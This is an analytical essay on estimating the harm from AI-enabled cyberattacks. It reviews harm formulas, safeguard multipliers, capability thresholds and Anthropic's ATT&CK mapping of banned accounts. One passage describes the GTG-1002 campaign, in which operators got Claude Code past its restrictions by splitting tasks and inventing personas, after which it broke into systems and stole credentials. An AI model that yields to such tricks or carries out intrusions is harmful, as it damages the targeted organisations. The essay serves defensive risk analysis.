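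The total is $67.9 billion. The 60% comes from Mythos Preview completing six of its ten runs in The Last Ones, but the other numbers in the first four columns are the researchers' own assumptions. Some are hard to believe. For example, their 10% baseline success rate for attacks on critical infrastructure would mean six successful $3 billion attacks every year even without AI.

Almost three-quarters of the added harm comes from the first four rows, which cover huge numbers of fairly small crimes. Only the last two rows have an average loss above $1 billion, and together they add about $10 million a year. The researchers apply SB 53's $1 billion threshold to yearly harm, although the law applies it to single incidents. By their figures, a model could be 68 times over the threshold while hardly ever causing the kind of catastrophe the law describes.

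### One row, recalculated

The row for ransomware against large companies is the easiest to check, because its success rate comes from a test. AI adds 10% to 50,000 attempts, which makes 5,000, and 60% of these succeed at a cost of $4 million each:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion.

The success rate is also the number with the most conflicting evidence. Anterola and colleagues have a second estimate, from a matrix of conditional probabilities, with the phases of an attack in its rows and types of attack in its columns. For this kind of attack, the chances of getting in, running code, gaining higher privileges, moving through the network, collecting data, removing it and doing damage multiply to

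0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084.

That is a seventh of 60%. Anterola and colleagues describe the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and don't resolve the conflict. But the seven probabilities match SaferAI's no-AI baseline for ransomware against small companies, while the 60% is for an AI that starts inside a simulated network with nobody defending it. The figures differ partly because they measure different things, and neither is the success rate of AI-assisted criminals against large companies.

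Changing only this input gives a wide range of answers:

| Success rate | Where it comes from | Added harm from this row |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4% | The matrix | $1.7 billion |
| 26% | Low end of the 95% interval for six completions in ten runs | $5.2 billion |
| 36% | The 60%, multiplied by the matrix's 60% chance of getting in | $7.2 billion |
| 60% | The researchers' choice | $12 billion |
| 88% | High end of the same interval | $17.6 billion |

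The row also leaves out any help AI gives to attempts that criminals would have made anyway. The researchers assume that half of those attempts succeed. If AI raised that success rate to 60% as well, the existing 50,000 attempts would cause another $20 billion in harm, more than any figure in the table.

The grand total is less sensitive to the success rate than to the number of extra attempts AI adds, which nobody has measured. Using a success rate of 8.4% in both rows for large companies lowers the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion. Halving the extra attempts in every row would halve the total. The total would be $13.6 billion if global damage were $100 billion, the low end of its interval, and $135.8 billion if it were $1 trillion, the high end.

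Defenders' use of AI could also lower the total. Anterola and colleagues leave it out of their main estimate but calculate that if it cancelled three-quarters of the harm in the first four rows, $30.7 billion would remain. All of these totals are far above $1 billion, so they consider the conclusion about public access reliable, but not the dollar figures.

That conclusion may be robust because the $1 billion threshold is so low, at 0.2% of the assumed global damage. The same calculation gives about $50 billion for models that never complete The Last Ones, so models that came before Mythos Preview would also have exceeded the threshold. Since nearly every recent model exceeds it, it can't help a company decide which of them needs special treatment.

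### Safeguards as a multiplier

The calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing the same model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm from public access by a number for each type of release:

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
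| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Almost 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier is itself a small formula:

**multiplier = access × capability kept × speed × chance of avoiding detection + leakage**

Leakage covers harm by other routes, such as theft of the model. When only vetted customers have access, the multiplier is lowest for amateurs, who rarely pass an identity check, and highest for state hackers, who can pose as a legitimate business.

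All the multipliers are assumptions, and the one for vetted customers determines whether the harm from such a release stays below $1 billion. If vetting and monitoring left 3% of the harm from the first two rows instead of 0.1%, the total for vetted customers would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.1 billion, which is above the threshold. A company would be unlikely to notice this difference unless it measured how often its identity checks accept false identities, how often its monitoring misses an attack and how often criminals take over genuine accounts.

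To cut the harm from $67.9 billion to $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce it to 1.5% of what public access would cause. The target is 7.4% if global damage is $100 billion and 0.7% if it is $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues offer such percentages as targets for an independent audit and do not claim that any company meets them.

### The proposed minimum

Anterola and colleagues fall back on a test to set the threshold itself. They propose that a model get stronger safeguards once it can complete The Last Ones at least once on a budget of 100 million tokens, with the software and number of runs fixed in advance. Higher thresholds would cover finding flaws without human help and, above that, whole attacks on well-defended targets. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have crossed the lowest threshold in April, and Kimi K3 in July.

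The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from crossing the threshold. With the type of interval used, however, one completion is always enough. For one success in ten runs, the lower end is 0.25%. Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes 5% of its attempts has a 40% chance of crossing it in ten runs and a 99% chance in a hundred.

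Anterola and colleagues write that this minimum would still apply even if their dollar estimates changed. They use their harm model to explain why the ability to complete an attack matters, but the trigger is a capability threshold.

Capability thresholds let a company test a model before release, when there is no actual harm to measure, and let another laboratory repeat the test. It is also easier to agree on whether a model took over a simulated network than on whether it adds $1 billion or $10 billion in harm. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that capability thresholds are popular because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and track danger better than the amount of computing power used in training.

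A capability threshold can't show whether safeguards are sufficient. Mythos Preview has the same abilities whether ten vetted companies or ten million people can use it. A harm threshold requires the company to estimate how much access criminals will have, and it also counts the small, common crimes that a test of advanced hacking misses. A capability test could determine when a company must act, and a harm model could then determine how effective its safeguards must be. The harm model would need measurements of how well safeguards work, and few of these are public.

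Neither kind of threshold determines how much harm is acceptable. Jackson and colleagues call this a question for society, and say that leaving it to the market may lead to a bad outcome because the people harmed by cyberattacks are rarely the ones who decide to release a model.

### Who should build and check the models

A company that may release a model only if its own risk estimate is low enough has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Jackson and colleagues report that some participants in the workshop of 22 experts wanted developers to produce at least a basic risk model and outside evaluators to test, challenge or extend it with their own information. An organisation that helps a developer build its risk model should not also audit it.

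The usual way to validate a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the worst AI-enabled attacks have not happened, and records of lesser ones are poor. The participants didn't resolve this problem, but they suggested ways to check parts of a model. One is to run an uplift study of a single attack step and compare the result with the model's estimate for that step. Another is to vary the uncertain inputs and see whether the ranking of the most important factors stays the same, though a stable ranking doesn't show that the model is accurate.

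They also wanted a record of every assumption and the evidence for it, so that those who maintain a risk model can see which numbers a new incident has made out of date. Most agreed that models should be updated after events such as the arrival of a much stronger AI model or a new kind of attack, as well as on a regular schedule. Numbers can become outdated quickly. Anterola and colleagues' paper treats a score of about 20% as the best on CyberGym's full set of flaws, although OpenAI had reported 86% on the benchmark a month earlier, using its own software.

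Maintaining the models would require data that companies are reluctant to share. The participants pointed to NASA's aviation reporting system, which was set up because companies hesitated to report directly to their regulator. They proposed something similar for AI, along with legal protection for companies that disclose a risk before they have fixed it. The public would see the general findings, but only trusted technical bodies would see the detailed attack scenarios, because those could help criminals.

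Some looked to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which draws on many independently built models, as an example of how to combine the results. They also saw that working by consensus leaves the panel open to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that AI companies would have similar motives.

Jackson and colleagues note that a threshold may call for cautious, upper-end estimates, whereas a rough or low estimate can be enough for choosing which defence to improve first. If a risk model gives only a lower bound, a result above the threshold is a good reason to hold an AI model back, but a result below it doesn't show that release is safe.

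## What recorded misuse shows when mapped to ATT&CK

Checking a risk model against real attacks requires records of misuse, and AI companies hold some of the most useful ones. These companies can read what attackers asked their AI models to do, including requests that never led to an attack, while a victim sees only what happened to its own systems. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic used such records in their June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts.

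### From banned accounts to 13,873 observations

Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards or its investigators identified them. Guru and colleagues excluded other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail about what the user had done. They summarised each remaining account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques and sub-techniques, covering all 14 tactics in the version of ATT&CK they used.

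That is about 17 observations per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques. The two figures are so close that Guru and colleagues probably counted each technique once per account, however often the user came back to it. If so, someone who asked for one malicious script and someone who spent six months developing malware would each add one observation of malware development. The data would measure how many attackers use AI for a technique, but not how much they use it.

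(Verizon's similar median of 15 methods is not independent confirmation. Anthropic supplied Verizon with 11 months of its data for the 2026 breach report.)

### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part | Points | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, signs from threat intelligence, attempts to avoid detection |
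| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's ability to help with the harm requested, and access through Claude Code or a programming interface, which make automation easier |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or possible consequences of the AI's help |

The components have names similar to those in the threat, vulnerability and consequence formula that Cox criticised, but Guru and colleagues add them instead of multiplying them. Suppose a user has written working malware but there is no known victim. If we invent scores of 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 0 for impact, the sum is 60 but the product is zero. Adding makes sense for Anthropic, which wants to notice such a user before there is a victim. However, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. It doesn't measure expected harm either, so a modeller can't assume that an account with 60 points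 is twice as dangerous as one with 30.

Claude's grading of each user's skill has little effect on the ranking of accounts. When Guru and colleagues left skill out, the top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the new ranking of all 832 had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the original (1 means an identical order). But automated classifiers also supply part of the impact score, and leaving out skill doesn't show whether the other components measure danger. Checking that would require comparing the scores with confirmed break-ins or losses.

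### Shares of accounts and shares of observations

The study reports some results as shares of accounts and others as shares of observations, which are easy to mix up:

| What users did with AI | Share of accounts | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|
| Evade or disable defences | 84.4% | More than 8.7% |
| Write malware | 67.3% | At least 4.0% |
| Disguise files or code | 64.7% | At least 3.9% |
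| Move through a network (lateral movement) | 6.5% | 0.7% |

The "at least" figures come from counting one observation for each account that used the technique. An account can appear in several rows, so the shares of accounts add up to far more than 100%. Malware was about ten times as common as lateral movement when measured in accounts (560 against 54), but comparing the 67.3% for malware with the 0.7% for lateral movement would make it seem almost a hundred times as common.

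Shares of observations also depend on how finely MITRE divides a tactic. ATT&CK had 64 techniques for evading defences, including those for mobile phones, and a user who tried several added several observations. Shares of accounts are therefore better for estimating how many attackers want help with a given step.

Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI mostly to prepare, and much less once they are inside a network. That may be right, but the low share for lateral movement means only that few of these users asked for help with it, not that AI is of little use for it. Many attackers never get that far. In the invented ransomware example, only one attempt in ten reaches lateral movement. Anthropic may also have banned some users while they were still writing their malware.

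Those who did had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. The scoring method may partly explain this link, because it adds points for clear intent and for the ability to do serious damage, and a user who is already working inside a victim's network has both.

### Riskier users or better detection

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) treats the rise as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous. Users also shifted towards work inside networks. AI help with finding accounts in a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while help with phishing fell by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16, so users seem to have changed which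 techniques they used AI for without using it for more of them.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could explain the whole rise if Anthropic had become about two and a half times as likely to catch a riskier account and no more likely to catch a low-risk one. That would be a big improvement in six months, but a smaller one could still explain part of the rise.

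Claude also became more capable during the year. The vulnerability part of the score reflects what the model can do, so the same request might have scored higher in early 2026 than in early 2025. Unlike a rise caused by better detection, this would reflect a real increase in risk, though a change in the attackers would not be the cause.

The study's claim that more attackers are using AI needs different evidence, because the share of risky accounts can rise even as the total number of accounts falls. This could happen, for example, if many low-risk users moved to another company's model.

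### GTG-1002's ordinary profile

The espionage account with the maximum score belonged to GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a hacking group that probably works for China. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* made the case public in November 2025. According to MITRE, the group's roughly 30 targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government bodies.

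The operators connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools, so it could run them as well as recommend them. They got around its restrictions partly by splitting the attack into separate tasks and inventing personas. Claude then surveyed the targets' systems, broke into some of them, collected passwords, moved to other computers and sorted the data it found. It changed its approach when it came across systems nobody had told it about. People chose the targets, approved the important steps and directed the final download of stolen data.

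All of this activity maps to only 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics, and many less dangerous accounts used as many techniques or more. The number of techniques also varied little with skill, averaging about 16 for the least skilled users and about 20 for the most skilled.

Counting techniques fails here because a technique counts the same whether someone asks about it or uses it. Someone who asks a chatbot about 35 techniques and never attacks anyone has a longer list than GTG-1002. The count is also the same whether a person uses the 30 techniques on one company over a month or an agent uses them on 30 organisations at once, although the second case means many more attempts per attacker in the risk formula. Defenders have a similar problem when they count the techniques they can detect. In a case study of Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that stayed hidden for years, the Center for Threat-Informed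 Defense found that high coverage on paper can hide gaps in the actual defences.

Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous attackers increasingly differ from others in the software they build around a model to link the stages of an attack. This is a reasonable reading of GTG-1002, but one case can't establish a general rule. To test the conclusion, Anthropic would have to rate all 832 accounts on how independently the AI worked and see whether that rating predicts successful break-ins better than the attacker's skill or the number of techniques used.

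### Does ATT&CK need a code for autonomy?

Guru and colleagues placed every observation in an existing ATT&CK category, but they had no category for an AI that runs a whole attack, decides where to go next and acts on its decisions without waiting for a person. They propose new categories that cut across the tactics, and Anthropic says it is discussing the matter with MITRE.

MITRE has since covered more AI-related activity. The study used the version of ATT&CK that preceded the April 2026 update, which added a technique for attackers who query public AI services, according to the security site Hermes Codex. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* maps GTG-1002's attack to individual techniques. But MITRE added no tactic for company networks in October, so it seems not to have created the cross-cutting category Anthropic suggests.

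The reason may be a difference of principle. Hermes Codex reports MITRE's view that AI changes the scale and tools of attacks but not attackers' goals. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) similarly explains that the catalogue describes behaviour rather than particular tools. This is sensible for someone defending the kitchen wholesaler, because a stolen password poses the same problem whether a person or an agent types it in.

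For a risk model, though, scale is one of the main things to measure. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes an attack on an internet provider. Seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft's investigators recovered, the attacker's AI agents were searching subscriber records, and after 13 minutes they had spread to three more servers. When they couldn't connect to the outside directly, they set up another route through the network. An analyst could probably code each of these actions with existing techniques, but the codes would be the same however long the attack took.

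The agents also did several of these things at once, so one could fail while the others continued. This fits poorly with a model in which an attack is a single chain that ends at the first failed step.

A new code for autonomy would help analysts find such cases. Modellers would also need numbers recorded separately for each incident, such as how many targets one operator can handle, how long the agent works between human decisions and how often it recovers from a failure.

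### Attackers that Anthropic can't see

The study covers only Claude users whom Anthropic caught, and some kinds of misuse are probably much easier to catch than others. A request for ransomware looks suspicious, while a question about why a remote login fails could come from any technician.

In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 malicious users ask for malware and the other 600 ask only harmless-looking questions. The company catches half of the first group (200 accounts) and a tenth of the second (60 accounts). Malware appears in 77% of the banned accounts, although only 40% of the malicious users asked for it. For the same reason, the study's 67.3% for malware could be too high and its 6.5% for lateral movement could be too low.

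Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, but several people can share one account, and one group can open several, so the 832 accounts could belong to fewer than 832 attackers.

The restriction to one provider became more important in autumn 2026, when attackers began using ready-made software for running AI agents. One such program is ARTEX, whose developer built it for authorised security tests and withdrew it soon after criminals began to abuse it. Decipher reports that the FBI examined copies that attackers controlled and found mostly Chinese models, especially cheap ones from DeepSeek. Anthropic can't ban someone who runs a different company's model on their own computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini.

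### The rise in autumn 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed the rise to attackers combining ready-made software with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resulting agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But the agency had seen no new kinds of weakness, and it said a typical attacker could have done the same things with existing tools. It added that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of these attacks, and that they were still easy to detect, although future tools may be quieter.

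Three weeks earlier, officials had sounded less certain. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was uncovering software flaws in record numbers, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements don't necessarily conflict. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) lists passwords left in published code, misconfigured systems and missing login checks among the weaknesses behind the British incidents. An attacker can use these without exploiting a newly discovered flaw, so a model that tracked AI's effect only through exploits would miss much of this activity.

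Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in the same week, and four of them succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers got into two of those operators' systems but caused no major disruption. Italy's national response team observed agents breaking into many systems within a few hours.

Four successes among five reported attacks do not establish an 80% success rate, because the victims came forward voluntarily. A company that suffers a break-in has more reason to call the authorities than one whose firewall blocked an AI agent, and the second company may not even notice the attempt. The Swiss agency's first notice mentioned only successful attacks, and the agency has not explained why the count changed two days later. The agency also reported that the number of freely available AI attack tools has nearly doubled since October,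 but this does not measure how many attacks took place.

Published incidents are also becoming more frequent. Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, introduced a website that collects and grades them, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026):

| Year | Reported incidents | Incidents in which AI did part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
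| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

At the rate so far, 2026 would have about 200 incidents, two and a half times as many as 2025. The share in which AI itself carried out part of the attack rose from 16% to 45%. According to the site, some of the growth may come from journalists and security companies paying more attention to AI, because it counts published reports. It grades the evidence as confirmed for 146 of the 289 incidents, and only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers.

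The unit of counting is another difficulty, because the list includes frauds with faked voices and video calls alongside break-ins, and each operation gets one entry whatever its size. The AI Incident Database likewise records the campaign in *Chinese State-Sponsored GTG-1002 Leverages Claude AI and MCP for Cyberespionage* (2025) as a single incident, although it had around 30 targets. If agents let each attacker reach more victims, the number of attacks could grow much faster than the number of entries.

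### Which risk factors the records can update

The records have something to offer on each of the four factors in SaferAI's formula, but none of them comes with the totals needed to turn it into a rate:

| Risk factor | What the records contain | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 832 banned accounts in a year | The number of people behind them, and everyone who escaped detection or used another model |
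| Attempts per attacker | A rise in AI-assisted attacks, many of them run in parallel | All attempts, with and without AI, and the number of attackers who made them |
| Chance of success | Four of five in Switzerland, and several of about 30 for GTG-1002 | Failures that nobody noticed, and the success rate of similar attackers without AI |
| Harm per success | Some downtime in Britain and no major disruption in Switzerland | The loss to each victim |

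The evidence is probably strongest for an increase in the number of attempts. In the estimates from SaferAI's simulated experts, this factor was never the largest source of extra harm. But the autumn reports describe cheap agents that attack many targets at once with familiar methods, which suggests that those experts underestimated it.

To decide how far to raise the estimated number of attempts, a modeller needs a count of all attacks, not just those in which an investigator found signs of AI. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a month, 100 of them with AI. If attackers who used to work by hand switch to agents, the number with AI could rise to 400 while the total stays at 1,000.

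Careless use of the records could make an estimate of the chance of success less accurate. Suppose a modeller thinks that 5% of attacks by AI agents succeed and is as confident as if they had watched 100 attempts. Adding the five Swiss cases, four of which were break-ins, gives 9 successes in 105 and raises the estimate to 8.6%. But if another 95 attacks on Swiss organisations had failed without anyone reporting them, the correct total would be 9 in 200, or 4.5%, which is lower than the modeller's original estimate.

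GTG-1002's campaign is more informative on this point, because Anthropic could see the attempts that failed. If "several" successes means three to five, the group got into 10% to 17% of its roughly 30 targets. This was one campaign by a group that was probably state-backed, so it is weak evidence about ordinary criminals. But AI companies could produce similar figures for many more accounts by reporting how many users tried to get into a network, how many succeeded, and how many then gained administrator rights. Those counts would give the conditional probabilities that SaferAI had to ask experts to guess. Anthropic's study counts the accounts that asked for help with each step, not the ones that completed it.

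The harm is hardest to update, particularly for espionage. *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin* (Saxton, 2026) summarises a later Anthropic report on a group with apparent links to Russian intelligence, which targeted more than 20 organisations between March and August 2026. The group stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system from a military manufacturer and spent several days working out the product's design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. There is no ransom or insurance claim to measure the financial loss, and much of the damage may depend on what somebody builds with the information years later.
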